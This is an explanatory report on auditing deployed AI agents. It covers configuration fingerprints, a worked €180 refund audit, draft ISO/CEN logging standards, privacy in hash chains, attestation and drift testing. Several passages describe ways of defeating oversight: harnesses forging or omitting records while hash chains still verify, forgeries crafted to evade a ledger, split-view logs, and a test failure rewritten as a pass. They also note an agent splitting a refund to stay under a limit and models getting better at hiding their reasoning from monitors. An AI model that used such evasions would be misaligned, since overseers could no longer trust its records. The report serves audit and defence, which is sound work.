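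It is probably safer to compute the fingerprint with the tools in the order the model receives them. That order may affect which tool the model picks, so sorting the tools by name could give two slightly different agents the same fingerprint. Without sorting, though, there will be some false alarms, because the fingerprint changes when the harness happens to load the same tools in a different order.

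Instructions often contain blanks that the harness fills in, such as today's date or the customer's name. The program should hash the template with the blanks unfilled and record the values in the action record. If it hashed the completed text, every conversation would have its own fingerprint.

A mismatch between two fingerprints shows that something changed, but not what. If the program also stores a hash for each component, the auditor can see at once which components changed, for example the model but not the instructions.

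The fingerprint leaves out everything the company can't read or didn't list, such as the servers behind a rented model. A payment company can also change what its refund tool does without changing the tool's definition. The documents the agent looks up during a conversation aren't in the fingerprint either, unless the company treats the whole collection as a versioned component.

Memory is the hardest part to include in the fingerprint, because it changes constantly and often in ways that don't matter to the action being audited. The harness usually gives the model only a few notes from memory at a time, so a new note about one customer may be irrelevant to another customer's refund. If the company later has to delete a customer's data from memory, nobody can recalculate the old fingerprint to check it.

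The company can instead keep memory out of the fingerprint and record it separately. The harness logs each note the agent saves, with the time and source, and each action record lists the notes the model received. If an auditor finds that the model had read "this customer is always honest, skip the checks" before paying, the log of saved notes will show when the agent saved that note and which conversation it came from. If an agent had its original instructions but altered memories, like the one in Tallam's experiment, its fingerprint would still match, but its list of notes would differ.

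### Tracing a €180 refund

In this invented example, the shop approves its refund agent in March with a limit of €200 per refund. Later an employee edits the prompt, an engineer replaces the model, and the agent pays a customer €180. The table gives only the first four characters of each fingerprint.

| Entry | Date in 2026 | Content | Fingerprint | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval A-17 | 2 March | Refunds of up to €200 for returned goods, until 31 December. The product owner may approve prompt edits. A new model needs a new approval from the head of customer service. | 3fa9 | Head of customer service, 2 March |
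| Change C-1 | 14 April | Prompt edit: the agent now asks for a photo of damaged goods. Testers ran 300 cases and found no new errors. | 3fa9 → 81d0 | Product owner, 13 April |
| Change C-2 | 9 June | Model replaced with its successor. No assessment. | 81d0 → c47e | None |
| Action R-5521 | 23 June, 10:42 | Refund of €180 | c47e | None required up to €200 |

The action record for R-5521 contains:

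- **Request:** customer chat 70412, asking for a refund on returned headphones
- **Configuration in force:** c47e
- **Tool call:** issue_refund, with order 88213, amount €180.00 and the original card as arguments
- **Grant:** G-902 from the payment system, for refunds of up to €200 to the card used for the order
- **Result:** paid at 10:42
- **Human intervention:** none required

The auditor finds the €180 in the bank's records and matches it to R-5521, which has the fingerprint c47e. The approved baseline is 3fa9, but A-17 allows some changes, so the mismatch isn't yet a problem. The auditor looks for the change that produced c47e and finds C-2, the new model. Under A-17, a new model needs a new approval, and C-2 has no sign-off at all, so the chain back to the approval breaks there. The previous change, C-1, has the sign-off it needed, dated the day before the edit took effect, so the approval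 still covered the agent until 9 June.

Every check on the refund itself passed. The amount was €20 below the limit, the grant was valid, and no person had to approve the payment. A dashboard that flagged only refunds above €200 would have shown nothing unusual.

The auditor can conclude that an unapproved configuration paid the refund. The refund may still have been correct, since the customer may well have returned the headphones. The trail also doesn't show that the new model made any difference because, as Ojewale and colleagues note, an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their causes.

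The shop can also use the fingerprint to measure the size of the problem. If the agent paid 840 refunds averaging €45 with the fingerprint c47e between 9 and 23 June, an unapproved configuration has paid out €37,800. The shop can list these refunds and check a sample against its records of returned goods.

Small gaps in the entries would have limited what the auditor could find. Without a fingerprint in R-5521, the auditor would have to rely on the dates. The refund came two weeks after the swap, so the new model probably paid it. But if the engineer had first switched only a tenth of customers to the new model, the dates wouldn't show which model paid the refund. If C-2 were missing, the auditor couldn't trace c47e any further, and would know that something had changed but not what.

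Suppose the head of customer service notices the gap and approves the new model on 25 June. This approval covers later refunds, but R-5521 was still unapproved when the agent issued it. The entry must keep the date the approval was signed, because an entry with only the date of the model change would make the approval look earlier than it was.

A RiskWaiver would have suited the shop if the provider had retired the old model at short notice, leaving no time for a full assessment. The head of customer service could have let the new model run for 30 days with a €50 limit while testers worked on it, and the payment system could have lowered the grant to match. The system would then have rejected the €180 refund or passed it to a person. If the shop had required an Approval or a waiver before every deployment, the check would have caught the swap on 9 June, before the new model paid anyone.

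### What the draft standards require

No law currently requires these entries for a refund agent, but ISO and IEC are developing an international standard on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025) is the consultation draft. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the standard had reached its final draft, the last version before publication, by June 2026. The final text may differ from the 2025 draft.

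*AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), a draft from the European standards committee CEN, builds on the international draft and relates it to the EU AI Act. CEN submitted it to its national members for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, about six months before the Act's rules on recruitment and other listed high-risk uses begin to apply.

Companies don't have to follow such standards. But if the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a product which follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The Commission has done this for EN 18286, a related standard on quality management (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, October 2026).

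The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 largely lets the organisation choose which events to log, but the choice must be based on risk. The technical documentation must explain how the organisation chose the events, how accurate the timestamps are and what the system does if the log runs out of space. Log entries can include a time, a source, an event code, the data themselves and a severity level. The logging software must be able to link related entries, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible.

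Some of the wording is weaker than an auditor of R-5521 would want, because the case against the refund depends entirely on whether a sign-off came before or after it. Entries "should" have timestamps, and their order "should" match the order of events where feasible, but in standards "should" marks a recommendation, while "shall" marks a requirement.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists what the draft would have organisations log. Most of the list covers errors: the code and severity, the failed operation, retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery. These fields would have filled the gap in Nian and colleagues' email example, but they would add little about a refund that went smoothly. The list also includes component identifiers, which could hold a fingerprint, but VDE mentions no reference to an approval.

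Developers can't fully know what is worth logging until the system is running, a fair point the draft's introduction makes against fixing every field in advance. The European draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. Both ideas are compatible with Nian and colleagues' result if the company treats the fields its policies need as a minimum and adds others as it learns.

The European draft comes closer to addressing which version acted. For the purposes of the AI Act, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the system's automatic logs how it was functioning. The reconstruction must let an authority or the provider verify that the system ran "in conformity with the version placed on the market" and within its intended purpose. Logging must also help identify situations that could result in a substantial modification. The draft treats the absence of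 an expected change as an event too, so a system could log the missing sign-off on C-2.

For many deployers, however, the version placed on the market is the wrong baseline. If the shop bought its agent from a vendor and edited the prompt, a comparison with the vendor's version wouldn't show whether the shop's manager had approved the edit. The definition also relies on logs the system generates automatically, but people write approvals and usually store them elsewhere. A company that follows the draft will probably still have to build the approval layer and connect it to the logs itself.

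Some parts of an audit trail can use existing standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Ojewale and colleagues use its timestamp format, and Kadaboina uses its signature format. Proposals for agents are much less settled. Kadaboina describes AIGA, an Internet-Draft that would set different rules for authorising and logging actions depending on the level of risk. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. AIGA began as an individual draft, so it represented its author's views and had no IETF endorsement. A company can borrow ideas from such a draft but shouldn't tell an auditor that it follows an IETF standard.

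### Keeping personal data out of the chain

A refund agent's records contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. Under EU data protection law, the shop may not keep personal data longer than it needs it, and customers can often demand that the shop erase it. But each entry in a tamper-evident log commonly includes a hash of the previous entry, so deleting an old entry breaks the chain of hashes.

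The usual solution is to keep personal content out of the chain. For R-5521, the chain would hold the time, the fingerprint, the name of the tool, the amount, the grant and the result, plus a hash of the personal content. The customer's messages, the order number and the agent's replies would go into a separate store with stricter access. While the content exists, an auditor can hash it and check that the result matches the hash in the chain. To delete the content later, the shop removes it from the separate store and leaves the chain unchanged. Ojewale and colleagues' software takes this approach, logging hashes of requests and responses with at most a short preview, which it can redact.

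A plain hash of personal data isn't safe. A six-digit customer number has only a million possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in about a second to find the match. The shop should add a long random value to the content before hashing it, keep that value in the separate store and delete it with the content. Once the shop has deleted both, nobody can find the customer number by guessing. Until then, the hash may well count as personal data in law, because the shop can still connect it to a customer.

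After the deletion, an auditor could still trace the €180 back to C-2, because that part of the trail contains nothing about the customer. The auditor could no longer check whether the customer had reported a return. The shop therefore needs to decide which questions an auditor must still be able to answer once the personal content is gone, and to keep the fields needed to answer them in the chain.

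Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how a company designs its log, and their result on missing fields shows where that constraint causes problems. Suppose the shop allows each customer only one refund in 30 days. If it removes every trace of the customer from the chain, nobody can check this rule. It can instead give each customer a random code, put the code in the action records and keep the table that matches codes to names elsewhere. When the shop has to delete a customer's data, it deletes that customer's row from the table. An auditor can still see that one code received two refunds in a week, but not which customer the code belonged to. A determined person might still work out the name from the dates and amounts, so the shop should limit access to the chain too.

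Free text needs the most caution because people and models can put anything in it. The agent's explanations of its decisions and the notes it saves to memory may contain a customer's illness or bank details, even if no field is meant for them. These explanations and notes belong in the separate store. The duty to delete also applies to the agent's working memory, so the shop has to be able to find every note about a given customer there.

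Giving an outsider access to the logs creates another copy to control. According to VDE, the international draft would give third parties access only if they can store the logs securely and delete them when they no longer need them. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging each export as a separate event, so that the company can later see who inspected which evidence. The shop should also log each deletion, with its date, the rule that required it and the entries it affected. Otherwise an auditor who finds a hash with no content behind it can't tell whether the shop deleted the content to obey the law or someone got rid of evidence.

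## How can an outsider check that the trail is true and complete?

The auditor in the refund example relied on the shop's own records. R-5521 contained the fingerprint c47e because the harness wrote it there, and C-2 appeared in the change layer because the shop's software logged the new model. A dishonest shop could have changed the fingerprint after the customer complained, programmed the harness to write an approved fingerprint regardless of which version was running, or left the refund out of the trail. Auditors have inexpensive, reliable tools for detecting later edits. They need a record from someone outside the shop to detect an entry that was false from the start or is missing.

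### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If H is the hash function and h(n) is the hash of entry number n, then

h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1))

Changing the amount in R-5521 from €180 to €80 changes that entry's hash, so it no longer matches the copy in the next entry. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find the break there. But anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate every later hash, and the new chain will be as consistent as the old one.

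If the harness signs each log entry, an intruder without the secret key can't produce valid signatures for altered entries. The shop has the key, though, so signatures don't prevent it from altering the log.

Entries at the end of a log need separate protection. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a short test of a signed hash chain. The check detected changes to an entry's model, time, tool or arguments, but it didn't detect when entries were deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

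A checkpoint is a copy of the chain's latest hash, ideally with the number of entries, that somebody outside the company keeps. Suppose the shop emails both to its auditor every evening, and on 23 June the log has 48,210 entries. If the shop edits R-5521 in July, recalculates the chain and signs it again, the first 48,210 entries will no longer produce the hash the auditor received. If it deletes the last hundred entries, the count will be wrong too. A public timestamping service can do the same job as the auditor.

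The shop could also keep two chains and show one to its auditor and the other to a regulator. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes this attack, called a split view, and a related one called a rollback, in which the operator presents an older, once-valid copy of the log. With an ordinary log, readers can catch both by comparing the copies they received or by relying on independent witnesses.

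| Tool | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Edits and deletions in the middle of the log | A chain recalculated after the edit; entries cut from the end |
| Signature | Changes by anyone without the key | Changes by the keyholder |
| Outside checkpoint | Later changes to entries that the checkpoint covers | Changes made before the checkpoint; a second chain for other readers |

None of these tools can reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the harness pays a refund and logs nothing, the next entry takes the next number and includes the hash of the last recorded entry. The chain has no gap, the signatures are valid and the checkpoint matches. An entry that was false when the harness wrote it will also pass these checks. Nian and colleagues grade log protection on four levels (none, append-only, hash-chained and signed), and a log with false entries can still reach the highest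 level.

Checkpoints are still useful because they make the shop commit to a record of events before it knows which ones will matter. In June, for example, it doesn't know which refund a customer will dispute in August. This makes it harder for a company that kept honest records to cover up a mistake later.

### The Hearsay experiments

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what an auditor can learn from the record that a harness keeps about itself. They first checked whether sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None did, though three kept an append-only log written by the running software. The other thirteen had no such log. A language model examined the frameworks and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed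 on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that qualified.

The researchers then added a hash chain to one harness, the coding tool aider, and made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Harnesses also lose information unintentionally. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections of this or one similar kind affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

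To see whether careful readers notice such problems, the researchers had five harnesses carry out fourteen coding tasks and gave the records to three language models and a panel of people. With the record, the models identified the software fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code.

They were much worse at noticing false records. The researchers copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or invented one item in each copy. The models read the copies and the originals in separate sessions, and three people judged each one.

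| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% is less useful than it looks. If one record in a hundred were false, a reader with Gemini's error rates would raise about 50 false alarms for every forgery it caught. However, the researchers had refined their forgery method until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. Readers would probably do better against clumsier edits.

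The models also overstated the quality of their evidence. Each had to label which of its quotations rested on something other than the agent's own words, and the share labeled this way was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. An auditor who uses a model to review a log therefore shouldn't rely on the model's own assessment of how well the log supports its conclusions.

### Comparing the log with an independent record

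An independent record covers the same actions but is written by a system that the agent and its harness do not control. Dai and colleagues kept one at the two places that a harness can't avoid. One logging program, placed between the harness and the model, stored every request and reply, while another recorded every process that started and every file that changed. A short program then compared the independent record with the harness's record. Anything found only in the independent record had been omitted from the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record had been invented or rewritten.

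| Test | False records found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Records that aider falsified as it ran | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| Altered records from runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with exemptions added later |
| Altered records from runs with GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The ledger needs exemptions because a harness legitimately writes some text of its own. In the DeepSeek test, the researchers added some exemptions after reading the records, so the count of one false alarm is biased low. Most of the 37 were caused by the last tool output of a run, which the harness never sends back to the model. The GPT-5.5 test is stronger evidence because the researchers fixed every rule before the first run. The ledger also flagged SWE-agent's missing calls in 15 of those 84 records, but these were genuine omissions, not false alarms.

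The researchers also tried to defeat the method by giving a language model the rules and asking it to write forgeries that would pass. All 65 forgeries that used new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record passed. After a one-line repair, all 50 forgeries in a second round failed. In another test, a harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model or the record, so the ledger of model traffic also showed a pass. The process log still had the true exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, which exposed all 11 such cases.

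An operator who controls the ledger could rewrite it too. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. A deployer of a rented model may therefore already have an independent record to check the ledger against, if the provider stores the calls and will share them.

These results come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, with five harnesses and one operator. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers enforced a sandbox whose only way out was the logging program. In the other runs, they assumed that the harness couldn't bypass that program. A company's agent may use a browser, a dozen online services and other companies' agents, and run for months with a growing memory. A refund, for example, happens on the payment company's computers, where the shop can't log processes or exit codes. The shop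 would have to use the payment company's records, and Dai and colleagues didn't test whether such records are complete or easy to match. They also didn't test whether the ledger could detect a change of version.

### What makes a claim auditable?

Even with an independent record, an auditor has to know what to compare it with. "Our agent is safe" can't be checked against any log. Zhao and colleagues define a claim about an agent as auditable when it specifies four things:

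- the policy and its version;
- the actions and period covered;
- the records needed, each obtainable from a named writer;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The company and auditor have to agree on the criteria for three possible verdicts before anyone reads the records. A claim that every action met a policy is contradicted if the records establish that even one action broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

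Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". This doesn't specify a policy, period or record, so they replace it with the narrower claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, before the agent sends such an email, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names its recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent keeps a log of its actions, an authorisation server keeps a log of grants, and the mail gateway keeps a log of deliveries.

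An auditor who has only the agent's configuration cannot tell whether the trail is true and complete. The configuration shows that the agent can email any address and has an approval step, but not which emails it sent.

The auditor can use the three logs to check individual emails. For email tx-19, the authorisation server recorded the user's approval at 10:02:11 on 4 March. Four seconds later, the gateway delivered an attachment with the approved hash to the approved recipient, and the agent's log lists the same grant. This email complied, but the claim covers the whole month.

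Two days later the agent sent tx-23 to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window under the user's name, but neither that log nor the server's contains a matching grant. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim for all of March. The user may well have wanted to send it, but P-7 requires a grant, and the only evidence of consent is an entry written by the agent's own interface.

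For tx-31, the agent's log doesn't cite a grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. There may have been a grant, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failing. The last email appears at the gateway but not in the agent's signed log. The agent may have sent it by an unlogged route, someone may have removed the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. A gateway that recorded which program had connected to it could have settled the question.

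### Three conditions and a proof

A claim about an agent must meet three conditions before an auditor can call it supported. Auditors of company accounts know all three, but agents make them harder to meet.

1. **Coverage.** The evidence must rule out unrecorded violations, usually through an independent record that every relevant action has to reach.
2. **Authorisation.** If the policy requires approval of particular details, such as the recipient and attachment, independent records must show that a person approved those details.
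3. **Completeness as well as integrity.** Proof that nobody altered the entries is not proof that there are no others.

Zhao and colleagues use a simple model to prove that support is impossible without these conditions. In the model, the company being audited writes its own log and may leave actions out, but never records one that didn't happen. Independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and the company can't alter their records.

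The proof compares two possible histories that leave identical records, one in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. An auditor who reads only those records must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong in one of the histories, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

To apply this to coverage, imagine a month in which every email complied with the policy. Now add one email that broke it, which the agent didn't log and which bypassed the gateway. The claim that every email complied is now false, but the records are the same, so the auditor could not have called the claim supported even when it was true. Signatures and checkpoints don't help, because the extra email changes neither the signed entries nor their hashes. A similar argument applies to authorisation. If only the agent recorded the approval, the records could be identical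 even if nobody had approved anything.

The assumption that the company never invents entries is generous, since Dai and colleagues made a harness invent them. Without that assumption, claims would be even harder to support, because there would be more possible histories to rule out. Some contradictions could also become weaker, although a company has little reason to invent evidence against itself.

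Zhao and colleagues count a verdict as supported only if no possible history could make it wrong. This is much stricter than the standard in a financial audit, where the auditor works with samples and aims for reasonable assurance. They leave sampling and materiality aside and say that their verdicts are not assurance opinions. An auditor may reasonably accept some claims that are undecidable by this standard, provided the report states what the auditor has taken on trust. The method is also untested. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing it by planting known violations in a set of records, deleting some of the evidence and seeing whether auditors reach the right verdicts.

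### "The deployed agent is the one we documented"

This is the first of six common claims that Zhao and colleagues analyse. For the online shop, an auditable form of the claim might be that every refund the agent paid in June came from a configuration that approval A-17 covered at the time. The payment company's list would show which refunds took place. The harness's action records would supply the fingerprints, and the shop's registers of changes and approvals would show which fingerprints were approved.

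R-5521 contradicts this claim. The payment company confirms the refund, the shop's own entry gives the fingerprint c47e, and there is no approval for that configuration. The auditor only has to check that the register of approvals is complete, because a missing page could contain the sign-off.

The same claim about May is harder to judge. Suppose the payment company's list matches the action records one for one, and every record has the fingerprint 81d0, which A-17 covered. The auditor then knows that no refund is missing, but the harness is the only source for the fingerprint. If an engineer had tried out the new model for a week in May while the harness went on writing 81d0, the records would be the same, so the auditor can't tell whether the claim is true.

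A logging program like the one in the Hearsay experiments could run outside the harness and calculate its own fingerprint of the model's name, the instructions and the tool definitions, since every request to the model includes them. It would need the approved template to account for the dates and customers' names that vary in the instructions. The harness's release number and permission rules may never appear in a request, so another system, such as the one that installs new releases, would have to confirm them.

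The shop would then have good evidence of what its harness sent, but the provider decides which model actually handles the request, whatever name the request gives. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way to check which model was used. The provider publishes a hash of its model and sends, with each answer, a commitment to some of the numbers the model calculated while producing it. Auditors send ordinary-looking requests and then demand proof that the model matching the hash produced the answers. This works without special hardware, but the provider has to cooperate.

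### What secure hardware could add

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer where a program can run without the machine's owner being able to read or change it. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of the loaded code, called a measurement. In remote attestation, the hardware signs this measurement together with a random number the auditor just sent. The auditor checks that the signing key traces back to the manufacturer, that the measurement matches the approved software, and that the random number is the one just sent, since an old report would contain a different one. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a successful check is evidence that the machine was launched with the approved software.

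A deployer who rents a model normally can't connect the running model to its test results. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype, described in *Attestable Audits*, that could make this connection. The provider loads its model and an auditor loads the tests into a protected environment, and neither has to reveal what they loaded. The hardware then signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and tests to the score. When a customer later uses the model, each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the same model and score.

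The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 for a less compressed version on a graphics processor. Most of that gap came from the lack of a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expected graphics processors that support attestation to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. Shiina and colleagues used one, Nvidia's H100, in 2026.

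*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) applies attestation to action records. The hardware signs its measurements together with a hash of the action's outcome, so nobody can later attach the signature to a different outcome. In a small trial, the check detected a swapped model, an old report presented as new and a forged outcome. The trial showed that the protocol works, but it used a software imitation of the security chip and a stand-in for the model's hash, so it did not show that the protection holds on real hardware.

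Attestation can also help with completeness. Shiina and colleagues' system runs an agent in a protected environment and releases user data only after a separate ledger has confirmed an entry recording the exact contents, recipient and reason. The user can also verify that the agent writes to the same ledger the user reads, which prevents a split view. On a set of agent tasks with frequent calls to outside services, the extra entries added 0.44% to the running time. The system covers disclosures of data, but the same rule could apply to refunds. The design comes closer than any signed log to ruling out unrecorded actions, as long as the hardware is sound and somebody has checked that the program can't bypass the ledger.

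A measurement identifies software but doesn't describe what it does. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, notes that for a proprietary program, an outsider learns only that "something with this digest is running". Imamura proposes running automated audits in a protected environment and attesting to the results. A developer could still run many audits and publish only the favorable results, so the customer should specify which audits it requires.

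Attestation also covers only what the hardware measured. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a user verify that a published safety filter ran before an agent answered. But the agent loads after the measurement, so the developer could replace it without invalidating the proof. The measured program fixes which outside model service it calls, but the user has to trust that service to run the right model. One of the filters caught only 54% of the unsafe content in a test, so proof that it ran is modest evidence of safety. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the method as proof of safety. It also made responses about a third slower.

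For the shop's claim, attestation could confirm the model and perhaps the harness. The agent's memory and the documents it looks up change after launch, so the action record would still have to list them. Attestation doesn't show whether anyone approved the measured configuration, so the register of approvals is still necessary. The auditor also has to trust the manufacturer and whoever houses the machine, because people with physical access have extracted signing keys from current hardware.

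### What does it cost to record an action before it happens?

A checkpoint that every tool call must pass can provide the coverage that Zhao and colleagues require, if people other than the agent's operators run it. (Here "checkpoint" means a control on actions, not the stored hash of a log.) The main worry is that the checkpoint would slow the agent down.

Nian and colleagues tested their checkpoint, Aegis, on 1,000 consecutive calls. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. During that delay, Aegis extracts the text from each call, checks it for signs of risk, applies the company's policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person.

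Nian and colleagues don't list signing the record among the steps that make up this delay, but signing is unlikely to add much. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports a total of about 2.7 milliseconds for a different prototype, including 0.8 milliseconds for sealing the record.

False alarms will probably be a bigger problem than the delay. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set but also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that makes 10,000 harmless calls a month would cause 120 needless interruptions. The developers ran these tests themselves, and nobody else has replicated them. The company also has to close every other route to its tools, or the checkpoint's log will have the same gaps as the harness's.

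### Do the agent's explanations count as evidence?

Many logs include the agent's reasons for an action, such as "the customer returned the headphones within 14 days". Dai and colleagues class the agent's own words in a harness's record as narration, not corroboration. A copy of those words in an independent ledger proves that the model produced them, but not that the customer returned the headphones.

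The wording of an auditor's question can also determine whether a reviewer tests an agent's explanation or simply repeats it. The researchers added an invented sentence to aider's records and asked Claude Sonnet 5 what had happened in each run. It quoted the invention as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. When they asked outright whether the record was faithful, it flagged all 14.

The reasoning that a model writes out before it acts may be unreliable, like an explanation it gives afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows.

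An auditor can still check an explanation against other records. If the agent says the headphones came back but the warehouse has no entry for them, either the refund was a mistake or the warehouse's records have a gap. Statements that count against the agent deserve more weight. If the agent writes in its reasoning that it will split a €300 refund in two to stay below the limit, and the payment company's list shows two €150 refunds a minute apart, the auditor has good evidence of a deliberate breach. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence of good conduct, because the agent may not have written down its reasons.

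## How can a change in behaviour be found when the configuration looks the same?

Suppose every refund in late May has the approved fingerprint, 81d0, and the change layer shows no changes since the prompt edit in April, but customers complain that the shop's agent has become stricter. The provider may have altered the rented model or its servers without changing the name, as happened at Anthropic in 2025. The agent's memory may be affecting its decisions. Or the agent may not have changed, and customers may be making weaker claims. The shop can tell these explanations apart only if it measured the agent's behaviour at approval.

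### Building a behavioural profile

A behavioural profile is a stored set of measurements of how the approved agent acts. The shop can make and use one in four steps:

1. **Measure the approved agent.** Testers run it on a fixed set of cases and keep the full results, including decisions, tool calls and amounts. They then repeat the whole set with nothing changed, to find out how much the results vary by chance.
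2. **Rerun the set.** They use the same cases and scoring rules on a schedule, and also after complaints.
3. **Watch live actions.** The action records show how often the agent refuses a request or passes it to a person, and how much it pays on average. A supervised trial before launch can supply the first figures.
4. **Fix the trigger in advance.** The approval states how large a difference leads to a review, and who carries it out. Anyone who picks the threshold after seeing the results can pick one that the agent passes.

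*Measuring What Persists* (2026) argues that human ratings pick up drift only after it has been present for some time, so the shop may find out late if it relies on its staff to notice that the agent seems different.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose the approved agent pays the wrong amount in 1% of cases, and the shop wants to know if that rate has doubled. The usual formula for the number of runs in each sample is

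n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning that an unchanged agent would cause a false alarm in one comparison out of 20. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the test would catch a real doubling four times out of five. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs in each sample.

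| What the agent does | Rate at approval | Rate to detect | Runs in each sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a request | 20% | 30% | 290 |
| Passes a request to a person | 5% | 10% | 430 |
| Pays the wrong amount | 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| Pays the wrong person | 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

Common actions are therefore much easier to monitor than rare mistakes. The shop's agent pays about 60 refunds a day, so collecting 2,300 live refunds would take more than five weeks, and someone would have to judge whether each was correct. Counting refusals requires no such judgement. A shift in refusals is a good reason to check whether the agent is making more mistakes, though it doesn't prove that it is.

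If the shop tests the approved agent thoroughly enough once to know its failure rate almost exactly, each later comparison needs only about 1,000 runs. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Running 50 cases 46 times each gives 2,300 runs, but they mostly show how the agent handles those 50 cases.

### Rare failures and repeated tests

Before the April prompt edit, testers ran 300 cases and found no new errors. The true failure rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate 300 cases would show no failures about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

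Retesting is not a practical way to detect severe failures that are rare. If the agent sends money to a fraudster once in 10,000 requests, testers would need about 30,000 clean runs to rule out that rate. If an update made the failure ten times as common, a 300-run retest would have only a 26% chance of showing it at least once. The shop should instead write test cases designed to provoke the failure and set a hard limit in the payment system. It should also investigate the first real case rather than wait for a statistically significant number.

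Repeated testing causes false alarms. If the shop tests every week at 5% significance, an unchanged agent has a 93% chance of triggering at least one in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). Tracking 20 measures would produce about one false alarm a week. To correct for weekly testing, the shop could divide the 5% by 52, but each sample would then need about 5,100 runs to detect the same doubling. It often takes less work to draw a fresh sample after the first alarm and start a formal review only if the difference appears again.

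### What the 2023 ChatGPT study measured

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. Many users took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The change was not silent, because OpenAI had given the two versions different dated names.

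The first version of the study tested only prime numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" while the June model almost always guessed "composite". Because the original test included only primes, this change in guessing had looked like a collapse in mathematical ability.

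The figures above come from Chen and colleagues' revised test, which included composite numbers and still found a drop. However, most composites in a random sample have an easy factor such as 2, 3 or 5, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded any number with a factor below 30. The size of the decline therefore depended heavily on which numbers the testers chose.

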